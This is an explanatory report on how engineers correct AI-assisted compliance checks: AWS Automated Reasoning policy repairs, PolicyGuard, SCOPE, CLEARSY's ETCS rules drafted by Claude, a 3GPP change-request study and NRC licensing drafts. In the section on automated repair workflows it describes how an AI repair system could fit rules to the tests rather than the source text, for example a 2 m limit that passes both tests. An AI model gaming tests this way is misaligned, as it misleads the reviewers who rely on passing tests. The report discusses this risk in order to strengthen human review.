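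In *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, AWS advises experts to check the translation before they change the rules. If the test had given the distance as 200 cm and the tool had recorded `doorwayDistanceM = 200`, the result would have been SATISFIABLE, because the rule does not cover charging points 200 m away. The expert could fix this without changing the rule, by explaining in the variable's description how to convert centimetres. AWS gives a similar example in which the tool records an employee with "2 years" of service as having worked for 2 months.

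In the bollard test, the tool recorded the distance and the claim correctly. It left out "wall-mounted" only because the policy has no variable for it, and AWS treats a missing variable as a problem with the rules. The result also lists the rule that contradicts the statement, so the expert can check that rule against the source passage and find the exception.

### Correcting the formula

AWS calls the expert's correction an annotation, which can add, change or delete a variable or a rule. The expert can write a new rule in plain English for the tool to convert. The tool then builds a revised policy, and the expert reviews the proposed changes and selects "Accept changes".

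The bollard policy needs a new variable, `isWallMounted`, and a changed rule. The variable's description should specify that "free-standing" means the variable is false, so that the tool can translate the word.

The formula is easy to get wrong. The table below shows the results of four versions on two tests. Both tests use the claim that a charging point 2 m from a doorway does not need a bollard. The second test checks that each version still handles a free-standing charging point correctly, as the faulty rule did.

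| Version | Rule | Wall-mounted: should be VALID | Free-standing: should be INVALID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception dropped | `(=> (<= doorwayDistanceM 3) needsBollard)` | INVALID | INVALID |
| Exception only | `(=> isWallMounted (not needsBollard))` | VALID | SATISFIABLE |
| Exception as a condition | `(=> (and (<= doorwayDistanceM 3) (not isWallMounted)) needsBollard)` | SATISFIABLE | INVALID |
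| Both directions | `(=> (<= doorwayDistanceM 3) (= needsBollard (not isWallMounted)))` | VALID | INVALID |

The "exception only" version passes the test that prompted the repair, but it no longer requires a bollard anywhere. An expert who checked only that test would accept it. The second test reveals the error, which is why AWS lets experts save their tests and rerun them all after each change.

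The first test still fails after the exception is added as a condition, even though the rule then appears to match the sentence. The revised rule determines when a charging point needs a bollard but not when it doesn't, so the solver cannot prove that the wall-mounted charging point doesn't need one.

AWS's own troubleshooting advice has the same gap. To fix claims that should be INVALID, AWS gives the example of a policy that grants parental leave to every full-time employee, and suggests adding the condition that they have worked there for more than 12 months. But under An and colleagues' definitions, the claim that a new employee is eligible would then be SATISFIABLE, because the amended rule does not make anyone ineligible.

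The last version passes both tests. Within 3 m of a doorway, it requires a bollard exactly when the charging point is not wall-mounted. But this may go beyond what the specification means. If another clause required a bollard at every charging point beside a delivery lane, the two rules would contradict each other for a wall-mounted charging point close to both a doorway and a lane, and the tool would return IMPOSSIBLE. The "condition" version would be compatible with the lane rule, and the expert would then change the expected result of the first test to SATISFIABLE.

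So someone has to decide whether "unless" means that a wall-mounted charging point needs no bollard at all, or only that the doorway is no reason to require one. The expert may have to ask the specification owner for a ruling. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) points out that a language model may choose one reading without flagging the ambiguity, so VERIMED, the system it introduces, screens each requirement for ambiguity before translating it into logic.

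A saved test can also fail because it is out of date. If an old test checked the claim that a charging point 2 m from a doorway needs a bollard, without specifying how the charging point was mounted, its result would change from VALID to SATISFIABLE after the repair. The new result is right, because the answer now depends on the mounting. The expert should keep the repair and add "free-standing" to the test.

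### One correction for every site

An engineer could have overridden the incorrect flag on that one proposal only. But if 40 later proposals also had wall-mounted charging points near doorways, the engineer would have to override the same flag 40 more times, and by then might dismiss a correct bollard flag out of habit.

Correcting the rule avoids this because the tool builds the policy once and uses it for every later check. The correction becomes part of the formula that the solver applies, whereas coding agents can store corrections as plain-language instructions.

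A bad correction applies just as widely. If the expert accepted the "exception only" version, the tool would stop flagging missing bollards at every site, and engineers would see no wrong flag to object to. A new rule also doesn't change past decisions, so if the expert finds that the policy has been missing a requirement, someone has to check the earlier proposals again against the corrected policy.

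Amazon Logistics, Amazon's delivery arm, uses the tool to check proposals for installing electric vehicle charging points at its delivery stations against regional regulations and internal technical specifications. Engineers used to spend about 8 hours checking each proposal. The review now takes minutes, according to AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, published in April 2026.

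The team's review portal turns the technical specifications into policies. Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracts the engineering values from each proposal, and the tool checks them against the rules. This extraction can also introduce mistakes, since Claude might copy the wrong distance from a drawing. Like the miscounted stair, such a mistake should be fixed in the extraction step, not in the policy.

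Paula Garcia Carrasco, an engineer on the team, says in the post that "our experts remain the decision-makers". The team is well placed to make these decisions because, according to AWS's case study, it owns both the electrical standards and the design reviews. If the bollard clause were in one of its own standards, the team could decide what "unless" means and rewrite the sentence, but it could not do that for a regional regulation.

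A saving of almost 8 hours per review is large, if accurate. But AWS is describing its own product, used at its parent company. The post omits the number of wrong findings and overrides, and the hours experts spend building and correcting the policies. The tool probably saves time overall when a team reviews many similar sites, but might not for a specification the team uses twice a year.

### What "up to 99%" measures

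The results in AWS's own paper are very different from what its advertising suggests. AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", and its February 2026 announcement described this as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which sounds as if the tool recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers.

The nearest measure in the paper is soundness, which An and colleagues define as 1 minus the share of all the tool's decisions in which it declares a wrong answer valid. They tested the tool on 1,689 answers from the ConditionalQA-logic benchmark, of which 1,131 were correct and 558 were wrong. The tool declared 10 of the wrong answers valid, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

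It also marked only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%) as valid. Its accuracy was 42.4%, counting both correct confirmations and correct decisions to withhold confirmation. Soundness alone does not show that a tool is useful, since a tool that never confirmed any answer would have 100% soundness.

This trade was deliberate, because the aim was a check that people could rely on when it confirms an answer. Requiring all three translations to agree accounts for some of the correct answers the tool fails to confirm. With a single translation, it confirmed 28.0% of the correct answers, but soundness fell to 98.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the answers by itself with extended reasoning, confirmed 55.0% of the correct ones with a soundness of 97.1%. It let through 49 wrong answers, compared with 10 for AWS's tool.

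This tradeoff makes sense if confirmed designs skip human review and a wrong one could hurt somebody, but less so if the aim is to save engineers' time, because people would still have to review most of the correct designs. Amazon Logistics may do much better than 14.9%, since its portal checks structured engineering values against rules that experts have presumably vetted. AWS could settle this by publishing the share of proposals that the portal confirms.

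### When the system proposes the repair

In June 2026 AWS added two workflows that write corrections automatically. In the first, the expert supplies tests and the system finds the changes the policy needs to pass them, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The second rewrites the descriptions of variables and types to reduce ambiguous translations.

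The expert then reviews the proposed repair and accepts it. AWS's troubleshooting guide describes this step for annotations and the ambiguity workflow, and repairs from the test-driven workflow presumably go through a similar review. Customers who run the workflows from their own software could skip the review, since a script could fetch the revised policy and save it without anyone reading it.

This saves work because most building engineers have never written a formula in this notation, but they can tell whether a wall-mounted charging point should need a bollard. A chat assistant called Kiro can also explain to them why a test failed. In AWS's example, it traces one failure to a rule that requires 24 months of service and points out that the source document requires 12.

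The danger is that passing the tests becomes the goal. Both bollard tests used a distance of 2 m. This rule passes both:

`(=> (<= doorwayDistanceM 2) (= needsBollard (not isWallMounted)))`

It would also let a free-standing charging point 2.8 m from a doorway go without a bollard. The system is unlikely to change the 3 to a 2 in this case, but the two tests would not prevent it. The expert needs tests close to the limit, for example at 2.9 m, 3 m and 3.1 m. It would also help to keep a few tests out of the refinement run and use them only on the finished repair.

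AWS's guide contains a slip that such a test would catch. In one worked correction, the source document requires "12+ months" of service, which normally means 12 or more, but the corrected rule requires more than 12. A test with an employee at 24 months would pass, but the rule would give an employee with exactly 12 months an answer that the document doesn't support.

The tool can generate test scenarios itself by using the solver to explore what the policy allows. The expert then judges whether each scenario could happen. This is a good way to find combinations that nobody thought of, and it requires no translation, so a wrong result must come from the policy. But the scenarios can only use variables that the policy already has. Before the repair, no scenario could have included wall mounting, so the expert would have had to notice from the source text that the exception was missing.

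Whoever approves a repair should therefore compare the changed formula with the source passage, even when every test passes. AWS recommends starting with one section of a document and gradually adding others, because ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones. That advice matters more now that the system can produce repairs faster than an expert can read them.

### PolicyGuard and SCOPE

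Two papers from outside Amazon use similar designs, and they give a better idea of what happens when somebody repairs the rules.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a Fujitsu system that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiation guidelines. The system turns each guideline into a logical rule and a set of true-or-false questions about the contract. A language model answers the questions and cites the text that supports each answer. A solver then applies the rule, so the model never decides whether the contract complies.

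The test of PolicyGuard covered 95 guidelines and five contracts, which gave 475 decisions for the company's legal team to verify. PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the same model with a direct prompt. Most of the decisions were easy, though. Answering "compliant" every time would have scored 86.5%, and on one of the contracts would have narrowly beaten PolicyGuard. On that contract, about half of PolicyGuard's warnings were wrong and it missed a third of the problems, but there were only five to find.

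PolicyGuard's clearest benefit is consistency. It gave the same answer in all ten runs for 97% of the decisions. This matters for overrides because an expert who corrects a rule needs the next run to change only the decisions the correction affects.

Malik and colleagues also describe three disputes with legal experts. In one, a question asked whether the contract required the parties to mark information as confidential "at the time of disclosure". The guideline had no such time limit, so the experts removed those words from the question and left the rule unchanged. In another, the model answered the questions correctly but the rule combined the answers too broadly. The experts simplified the rule and tested it on the disputed clause and several others with different structures.

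In the third dispute, the rule was right and the warning was justified, but the lawyers decided that this contract needed no action. They recorded an exception for it and did not change the rule. That was a waiver, as this report uses the term, and it avoided the mistake that Seattle risked with its survey check. An engineer could similarly grant a waiver for a charging point if, say, a concrete planter already protected the doorway.

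These are three anecdotes, with no measurement of how much the experts' changes improved the results. PolicyGuard's automatic testing also has a weakness. It checks that each rule raises a warning on a passage that breaks the guideline, so a rule that also raises warnings about good clauses would pass. The second dispute was about such a rule.

In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) leave the repairs to AI models. Their system, from the company Plurai, turns a written policy into a program in which small language models answer narrow questions and ordinary Python code combines the answers. The code can count things or repeat a question for each part of a document. Mazza and Levi consider both tasks too difficult for stricter logical formats, and they include AWS's among these.

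SCOPE addresses the risk of fitting the program to only a few tests. After each repair, other models look for cases where the program and the policy are likely to conflict, and propose each case with the answer they expect. Another model, called the teacher, then reads the policy and answers without seeing theirs. SCOPE adds the case only if the two answers match. However, the teacher and the models that propose the cases all run on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may misread the policy in the same way. Without the added cases, accuracy fell on three of the four tasks, for example from 86.5% to 81.3% on one that involved checking research plans, and did not change on the fourth.

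SCOPE did much better than a direct prompt to the same small model on all four tasks, scoring 82% against 56% on a customer service task. Under that task's policy, an agent should pass a customer to a human after the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times, not counting messages with new information that changes the situation. One of the added cases showed that SCOPE's program had interpreted "changes the situation" too narrowly. In that case, a customer asks for a refund for a missing blender, then reports that the tracking page now lists it as delivered and asks again. The program counted the second message as a repeat.

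It is debatable whether the delivery notice changed the situation, since the customer still wanted the same refund. SCOPE resolved this by using the teacher model's reading. That may be fine for a company's customer service policy, but with a building specification, the model would in effect be making a ruling it has no authority to make. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on the teacher model's reading.

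SCOPE is also designed to keep repairs from breaking cases that already work. The model that analyses failures receives all the correctly decided cases too. It is instructed to find those most similar to the failure and confirm that the proposed change would not alter the decision in any of them. It must also base each change on the policy's text, so a 2 m limit for bollards would not be allowed, however well it fitted the examples.

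This check is weaker than a regression test because the model only predicts what the change will do. SCOPE runs the repaired program on all the cases in the next round, but it finally keeps the version that scores highest on the original human-labelled cases. It could therefore keep a repair that fixes five of those cases and breaks two. For a specification that protects people from vehicles, the two broken cases should block the repair until an expert has reviewed them and either corrected the rule or recorded why the expected answer has changed.

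## Railway signalling: a model drafts the rules, a solver tests them and an engineer confirms

Amazon Logistics owns some of the standards that its portal checks, so it can reword a clause that causes trouble. A railway engineer in Europe usually can't, because the specification for the European Train Control System (ETCS) is binding for every line and train that uses the system, and no single project has the right to change it.

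ETCS limits how far and how fast a train may travel, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds either limit. Some of the information for these limits comes from balises, beacons between the rails that send short messages called telegrams to trains passing over them. On many lines, a control centre also sends messages by radio. The specification consists of documents called Subsets, such as Subset-026, which contains the system requirements, and Subset-036, which covers the balises. UNISIG, a consortium of signalling manufacturers, does much of the work of maintaining the Subsets, according to Global Railway Review's *Amendment of the CCS TSI 2019*.

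The software on a train can work perfectly and still let the train go too fast if the data for the line is wrong. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) recall that in December 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS went through a turnout at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. French accident investigators then recommended that the people who assess ETCS data validation use testing and formal proof.

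Lecomte and Germain work at CLEARSY, a French company that checks railway data with formal logic. In its ValidAItion project, Claude drafts rules from the Subsets, a solver tests track data against them, and engineers review both the rules and the test results. Their paper is a progress report, and some of the work it describes is still planned.

### 147 rules in the catalogue, 22 in the solver

Claude helped the team compile a catalogue of 147 rules from four Subsets. The team then sorted the rules by whether track data alone was enough to check them.

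| Kind of rule | Number | Can the solver check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry, such as distances between balises | 43 | Yes |
| Content of telegrams | 45 | No, it needs fuller decoding of the telegrams |
| Behaviour of the equipment on the train | 30 | No, it needs a simulation of that equipment |
| Operating procedures and national settings | 19 | No, the track data does not contain them |
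| Encoding of individual bits | 10 | No, the encoding equipment and separate tests cover it |

The team has so far written 22 of the 43 checkable rules. Those 22 are about 15% of the full catalogue. The team has also written 60 rules that come from engineering practice or test whether the data is consistent, so the total of 82 is a poor guide to how much of the specification the solver covers.

Claude writes the rules in the mathematical language of B, a notation that combines set theory, logic and arithmetic. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 m apart, and it applies to every pair on the same segment of track. The solver returns OK if every pair passes, KO if a pair fails, with that pair as a counterexample, and NONE if the data contains nothing the rule applies to.

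Two balises at 120 m and 123.5 m along a segment are 3.5 m apart. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so it compares 350 with the 500 in the rule and returns KO. If Claude had written 5 instead of 500, the solver would return OK for these balises and for any others more than 5 cm apart.

Early drafts of the distance rules contained unscaled values. Lecomte and Germain report that the solver, the simulator or a reviewer caught each of the problems they describe, but they could not have reported problems that went unnoticed. Adding a pair of balises 4.9 m apart to the test data would expose the scaling mistake.

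The finished rule also has a gap, because it only compares balises on the same segment. Two balises 2 m apart will pass if a segment boundary runs between them. The team still has to write the checks that cross boundaries. Until then, an engineer can't take OK to mean that the layout meets the clause.

### What the tests have shown so far

The team ran its first 42 rules on a data set with planted errors. The solver returned 28 OKs, 7 KOs and 7 NONEs in about five minutes, and every KO matched a planted error. This is good evidence that the rules don't raise many false alarms. It is weaker evidence about missed errors, because Lecomte and Germain do not report how many errors they planted. The team also didn't plant one kind of error that its rules address, in which a speed profile or gradient fails to cover the whole distance a train may travel.

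Any report should list the seven NONE results in a separate column. For example, one rule limited the length of signalling loops, but there were no loops to check. Counting that result as a pass would repeat Seattle's mistake of treating silence as agreement.

When it wrote the paper, the team had run only three rules on a more realistic database. All three returned OK, but that database contained only a single track with three signals and six balises. The team expects few errors when it runs all 82 rules on its three realistic databases, because its own staff built those databases carefully. A customer's data for a new line would be a harder test.

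### The file that the simulator refused

Lecomte and Germain document one case, not involving the solver, in which their tools stopped a mistake by Claude. Claude had written a scenario file for CLEARSY's train simulator. The file had the right format and passed the project's own parsing checks, but the simulator rejected it during loading.

The simulator rejected the file because it lacked two digital fingerprints, which a separate program computes from the data so that the simulator can verify it. Claude had skipped that step. The check kept the file out of the project, as intended, but it would also have rejected a flawless track layout without fingerprints, so the event provides no evidence on whether the solver can catch a misread clause.

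The mistakes in Claude's rule drafts are more relevant. Some drafts confused a position measured from the start of a segment with one measured from the start of the line, and others applied the balise distance rule too broadly. The toolchain or a reviewer caught these mistakes too, and it would be useful to know which of the two did. A solver will often fail on a rule with the wrong data type, but it cannot detect that a well-formed rule goes further than the clause.

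### When an engineer disagrees with the solver

CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review each rule, and the project applies the same requirement to rules that Claude writes. The reviewer compares the rule with the clause and sends the rule back if Claude has misread the clause or if the rule demands more or less than the clause does.

People also review every KO before anyone acts on it. For the two balises 3.5 m apart, they might find that the planned layout does put them too close together, in which case someone has to move one. Or they might find that the data has the wrong position for one of them, in which case the layout is fine and the override corrects a factual error. If the rule itself is wrong, the correction should be made in every other project that used the rule.

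An OK result gives the reviewer much less to work with, because it comes without a counterexample. Lecomte and Germain acknowledge this weakness. A clause that nobody has turned into a rule cannot catch an error, and a wrong rule lets bad data through, so they keep humans responsible for reviewing the rules.

The data conversion needs the same attention. The solver is certified for checking software at the highest railway safety level. The programs that convert the simulator's database into solver input have no such certification, and the team developed some of them with Claude's help. If a conversion program dropped one of the two balises, the solver would have no pair to compare and the KO would disappear.

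It is not yet known how well the reviewers catch errors that the solver cannot detect. The paper lists eight kinds of material to review, with a reviewer and grounds for rejection for each, but leaves the number of rejections and the hours of work to a later paper. Those figures matter because the safety argument depends on the reviewers catching these errors.

### The proposed assistant

So far Claude has helped to build the checker. Lecomte and Germain also propose letting signalling engineers use a model in their daily work, but have not built this yet. For instance, an engineer with no training in formal logic could ask for a change to a gradient. The model would look up the data and propose an edit, the solver would run the affected rules, and the engineer would confirm the edit before it took effect.

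Claude can already read and edit the simulator's databases through a restricted interface that logs its actions. The proposal would also let the model run the solver and explain the results in ordinary language. This should help engineers who can't read B, but the explanation is another AI interpretation that could be wrong, so the counterexample and the clause should stay on screen beside it.

A log would pair each AI proposal with the solver's verdict. Lecomte and Germain regard this log as the basis for getting the tool approved for railway use and for meeting the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement. The log would also need to include the engineer's decision. If the solver passed a new gradient but the engineer rejected it because the hill is steeper than that, a log with only the proposal and the verdict would record the rejected edit as a success.

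### Who can settle a disputed clause

Lecomte and Germain want the formal rules to remain the source of truth. That is sensible if the alternative is to trust Claude, but each rule is somebody's reading of a clause. If two engineers disagree about the clause, they cannot use the rule to determine which of them is right.

The clause has legal force under European railway law, which contains Technical Specifications for Interoperability (TSIs) that set common requirements so that trains can cross borders. The EU directive's chapter *Technical Specifications for Interoperability* treats technical documents that a TSI refers to as mandatory annexes. The engineer can therefore reject Claude's reading and have the rule rewritten for the project, but cannot change the Subset. There is also a practical reason to leave the Subset unchanged, because if each line settled an unclear clause in its own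 way, a train built to one reading might respond incorrectly to the balises on a line built to another.

Even the project's own reading may not be final, because the EU Agency for Railways (ERA) is the system authority for ETCS and assesses the specifications in tenders for trackside equipment. International Railway Journal reported on these powers when the agency received them, in *ERA becomes EUAR as Fourth Railway Package technical pillar comes into force*.

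Changing the text requires a change request. Under ERA's *Change Control Management* (2022), requests may come from bodies that represent the railway sector, national safety authorities, member states, the European Commission or ERA itself. ERA's web page on the procedure mentions only the representative bodies. In either case, an engineer at CLEARSY would first have to persuade one of these organisations.

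The form requires a description of the problem, separate from any proposed solution. This is a good rule for disputes about wording, because ERA can then agree that a clause is unclear without accepting the engineer's preferred reading.

ERA's Core Team, mostly agency staff, checks the form, normally within five working days, and then decides what kind of problem it describes. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the 5 m between balises is measured between their centres or their nearest edges. If another passage defines the measuring point, the Core Team rejects the request and cites that passage. One of the engineers was wrong, and the project needs a correction. If the documents leave a gap or contradict each other, the Core Team treats the request as a report of an error in the specification. It classes a request for something new, such as a shorter distance for slow lines, as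 an enhancement.

A working group of outside experts usually drafts the solution as a list of exact changes to the documents. A Control Group of agency staff and sector representatives combines requests into packages and can also reject or postpone them. A Board then considers whether a package should go to the Commission. The Board does not have to be unanimous, but ERA should pass on any objectors' reasons. The Commission gives final approval.

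This is slow. Europe's Rail (2025), an EU research partnership that prepares some of these changes, expects ERA to make its next recommendations at the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. It planned to seek endorsement of the 2026 solutions early that year, so a dispute that starts now would probably have to wait for 2028. ERA can also publish a release that only fixes errors, which might be quicker.

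Projects can carry on in the meantime. ERA and the sector can look for a workaround, such as not using a certain function, but ERA can put it in the official application guide only if it would help other projects too. The Commission can also ask ERA for an opinion on a deficient TSI. Under the directive's chapter *Technical Specifications for Interoperability*, that opinion counts as an acceptable means of compliance until the TSI is revised, if the Commission so requests. Such an opinion comes close to an official ruling and is what the engineers in the balise dispute would need most.

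Whoever maintains the solver's rules has to track which release of the Subsets each railway line follows. ERA warns that a fix for a newer release may not work in an older one, for instance because the older text lacks the clause the fix refers to. Two lines might then need different rules for the same requirement. A regression test would have to separate the cases for each line, because otherwise a correct result for one would look like a failure on the other.

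ERA's records would make a good model for an override log. They show who changed which field and when, why a request was rejected or postponed, and the number of any later request that replaced it. ERA keeps them for at least ten years.

### Models that propose changes to mobile-network standards

Mobile networks have a similar process and a much larger archive. 3GPP, the organisation that writes the standards for 4G and 5G, has approved more than 200,000 change requests. *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this archive to test whether models could find flaws in the text of the standards.

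The researchers selected 200 approved requests that fixed security problems and used them to set three tasks. In the hardest, a model saw only the old wording and had to find the weakness. In an easier one, it also received the experts' explanation of the weakness and had to outline a revision. In the third, it saw a revision and had to work out what had been wrong with the old text.

One case concerned a counter that a SIM card sends to the network when the two get out of step. The card hides the counter *s* by combining it with a mask *k*, using an operation called XOR (written ⊕) that compares two numbers bit by bit. The mask depended only on a secret key and a random number from the network. An attacker who replayed the same random number could therefore make the card use the same mask for two counters:

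(s₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (s₂ ⊕ k) = s₁ ⊕ s₂

The mask cancels out, and the attacker learns how the two counters differ. The approved change made the mask depend on the counter as well, so each counter gets a different mask.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave an acceptable account of the weakness in 89.0 of the 200 cases with one attempt and 127.9 with five. GPT-4o did so in 16.0 and 29.2. When told the weakness, o3-mini outlined an acceptable revision in 186.8 cases with one attempt, so finding the weakness is clearly harder than outlining a revision. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

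The figures for five attempts need some care. Dong and colleagues let each model try every case ten times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would be acceptable. If *c* of the ten were acceptable, that chance is

1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model with three acceptable attempts out of ten scores 30% for one attempt, but 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, for five. The engineer who receives those five proposals still has to work out which of them is good. Five attempts at all 200 cases would give the engineer 1,000 proposals from o3-mini, of which about 555 would be unacceptable.

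The share of bad proposals could be higher in practice. Every clause in the test had a known weakness, but an engineer who scans a whole standard will mostly give the model sound clauses, and the test does not measure how often a model finds fault with those. Dong and colleagues worry about false alarms and warn that unverified proposals could overwhelm the analysts they are meant to help. Their specialised model identified the weaknesses behind all 30 known attacks they tried, with ten attempts at each, but they had already selected the relevant clauses for it.

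GPT-4o judged whether each proposal was acceptable by comparing it with the experts' explanation. Dong and colleagues set this judge's temperature to 0, which makes a model produce its most likely output instead of sampling. They repeated the proposals but report no repeated judgements of the same proposal, so the study does not show how much those judgements would vary.

*Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (2025) measured how much an AI judge's scores varied when DeepSeek and Gemma were each asked the same questions 20 times. The scores varied more for DeepSeek. The researchers suggest that the quality of DeepSeek's answers varied more. If so, the spread does not measure the judge's inconsistency alone. The test also used technical questions rather than proposed changes to a standard.

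Dong and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with people. Eight doctoral students in network security each assessed 25 answers, and 163 of their 200 decisions matched GPT-4o's. The researchers then showed the students GPT-4o's verdicts and explanations. The students changed 29 of the other 37 decisions to match GPT-4o's and made no changes in the opposite direction, so agreement rose from 81.5% to 96%.

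Dong and colleagues treat this as calibration, and some students may well have been too strict or too lenient at first. But it could also be automation bias. Including a few deliberately wrong verdicts with plausible explanations would have helped to distinguish the two.

Companies and other members of 3GPP submit the requests, and its technical specification groups decide whether to approve them, so none of these scores changes a standard. Dong and colleagues argue that even if models could do the whole job, "decision-making should not be ceded to LLMs".

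The archive was also hard to train on, because experts' reasons in change requests are often very short. Models trained on them directly got worse, so Dong and colleagues had other models write longer explanations. These explanations, together with further training, raised a small model's one-attempt score on explaining revisions from 27.4 to 106.4 cases.

But their example of a longer explanation seems to reverse the decision it explains. The approved change defined a setting inside an extension element of a message, because the existing definition left the setting without security protection. The model wrote that the setting should be taken out of that element to make it more secure. A model trained on this explanation would learn the opposite of what the experts approved.

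## Nuclear licensing: AI drafts and the risk that reviewers stop checking

In US nuclear licensing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both writes the rules and judges each application against them, whereas a railway engineer who disputes a clause has to persuade a European agency to take up the question. Developers have begun to draft parts of their applications with AI, and NRC staff have a chatbot that searches the agency's documents. Developers and the NRC both have people qualified to overturn an AI's wrong reading, but experiments in other fields suggest that qualified people often let a wrong answer stand.

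### What an application has to show

An applicant must show that its reactor meets the NRC's requirements. Most of the evidence is in the safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. The applicant also proposes the limits within which the plant must run, which US nuclear law calls "technical specifications". This meaning is much narrower than the usual one, so "licence limits" is clearer here.

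The federal rule, which eCFR's *Technical specifications* reproduces, distinguishes several kinds of licence limit. A safety limit protects a physical barrier that keeps radioactive material in. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. A limiting safety system setting is the value at which automatic equipment steps in, and it must be set so that the equipment corrects the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit. A limiting condition for operation is the minimum the plant needs to run safely. It can cover a temperature or pressure used as a starting point in the accident analysis.

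Numbers pass from the analysis into the licence almost unchanged. In an example from NRC training material, a safety analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) leads to the same licence limit. A drafting mistake can therefore become legally binding if nobody catches it.

The applicant is responsible for everything in the application, including any text that an AI wrote. NRC staff question the applicant through written requests for information and audits, then write their conclusions in a safety evaluation. If a reviewer finds a wrong temperature, the applicant has to revise the figure or defend it, and the reviewer decides whether the answer is good enough. So the applicant's expert can override an AI draft directly, but the NRC reviewer can only refuse to accept it.

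### How NRC staff put a disagreement on record

The NRC (2020) describes a non-concurrence process in which an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft can formally object while it is still awaiting approval. The employee should normally try an informal discussion first. On the non-concurrence form, the employee gives their reasons, the likely effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative.

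If the employee wants a written answer, a coordinator must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow it. A senior manager who ranks above the document's signer approves the response, and except in rare cases the signer waits for that approval before signing. The agency keeps the form even if the employee later agrees.

Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion instead. A panel of knowledgeable colleagues reviews it and a senior manager decides. The NRC (2023) aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within 77. Contractors may also file these opinions, but they may not use the non-concurrence process.

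Both procedures make someone with authority consider the objection, but neither lets the objector overturn anything. The forms preserve most of what an override record needs, except the AI's interpretation. If a reviewer asks the chatbot a question, recognizes that the answer is wrong and ignores it, there is no draft to object to and no reason to file a form. The next reviewer who asks the same question may get the same answer and believe it.

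The chatbot, SimplifAI, runs on an OpenAI model, answers from NRC documents and has been in use since August 2025, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC states in *How We Are Using AI* that it does not use AI "as a substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation". This formally reserves rulings for people, but a tool that finds three relevant passages and misses a fourth influences the ruling before a reviewer makes one.

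The tools are also moving closer to the reviews. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists the NRC's uses for generative AI, which include writing first drafts, licence renewals, power increases at existing plants and reviews of repeat advanced reactor designs. The agency is now rewriting its AI strategy. Its new chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants to save time without reducing the quality or independence of decisions, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

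### A 208-page chapter in a day

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had converted one of its safety documents into part of an NRC licence application. The department approves some demonstration reactors itself, but a developer who later wants a commercial licence has to recast the safety case for the NRC, which is slow. The test used Everstar's Gordian tool and a generic design for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor.

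Gordian wrote the 208-page chapter in about a day. The department estimates that a team of people would have needed four to six weeks.

Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes how Gordian retrieves passages from the source documents and a language model writes the text from them, with citations. Experts wrote "skill modules", or sets of instructions, for each step. The modules require a citation for every claim, map the source material to NRC requirements, list what each section must contain and include steps for the tool to check its own work. An improvement to a module therefore carries over to every later document, much as a corrected rule in Amazon's tool applies to every charging site.

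A subject expert reviewed the chapter and judged it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that people still have to correct. That is a respectable result for a day's work, but neither the department nor Nuclear News reports how many mistakes the expert found or how long the review took. At ten minutes a page, checking 208 pages would take about 35 hours. The AI would still save a lot of time, but a fair comparison with the team's four to six weeks has to include the review.

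A department spokesperson also told Nuclear News that Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. The department's announcement omits this and describes the tool's output as "computed and verified, not inferred". Both statements seem unlikely to be true of the same chapter, because deciding whether a number is a limit or part of a range means inferring it from the surrounding text.

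### 750 degrees or 900

In a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor, the helium coolant leaves the core at 700 to 750 °C in normal operation, and the safety limit for that temperature is 900 °C. One source document gives 750 °C as the "maximum outlet temperature", while another gives the 900 °C limit.

Suppose the AI draft says that the reactor operates at up to 900 °C. The accident analysis assumed that the helium would start no hotter than 750 °C. It found that if a circulator failed, the helium would heat up by another 120 °C before the loss of flow shut the reactor down:

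750 + 120 = 870 °C, which is 30 °C below the safety limit

850 + 120 = 970 °C, which is 70 °C above it

The draft appears to permit operation at 850 °C, and the accident analysis doesn't support that.

The opposite mistake is to set the limit too low. If the draft gives 750 °C as the safety limit, the automatic shutdown has to act before the helium gets that hot, so the reactor may trip during normal operation. If the helium reached 751 °C, the operator would have to shut down and wait for the NRC's permission to restart. A reviewer who looks only for unsafe numbers might miss this mistake because a stricter limit looks harmless.

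For the first mistake, the expert's override could read: "The upper operating temperature is 750 °C. The draft used 900 °C, which is the safety limit. Both source passages are attached." The override is a correction because the AI found two genuine numbers but misunderstood what one of them meant. The citation rule would not have prevented the mistake, since 900 °C does appear in the source.

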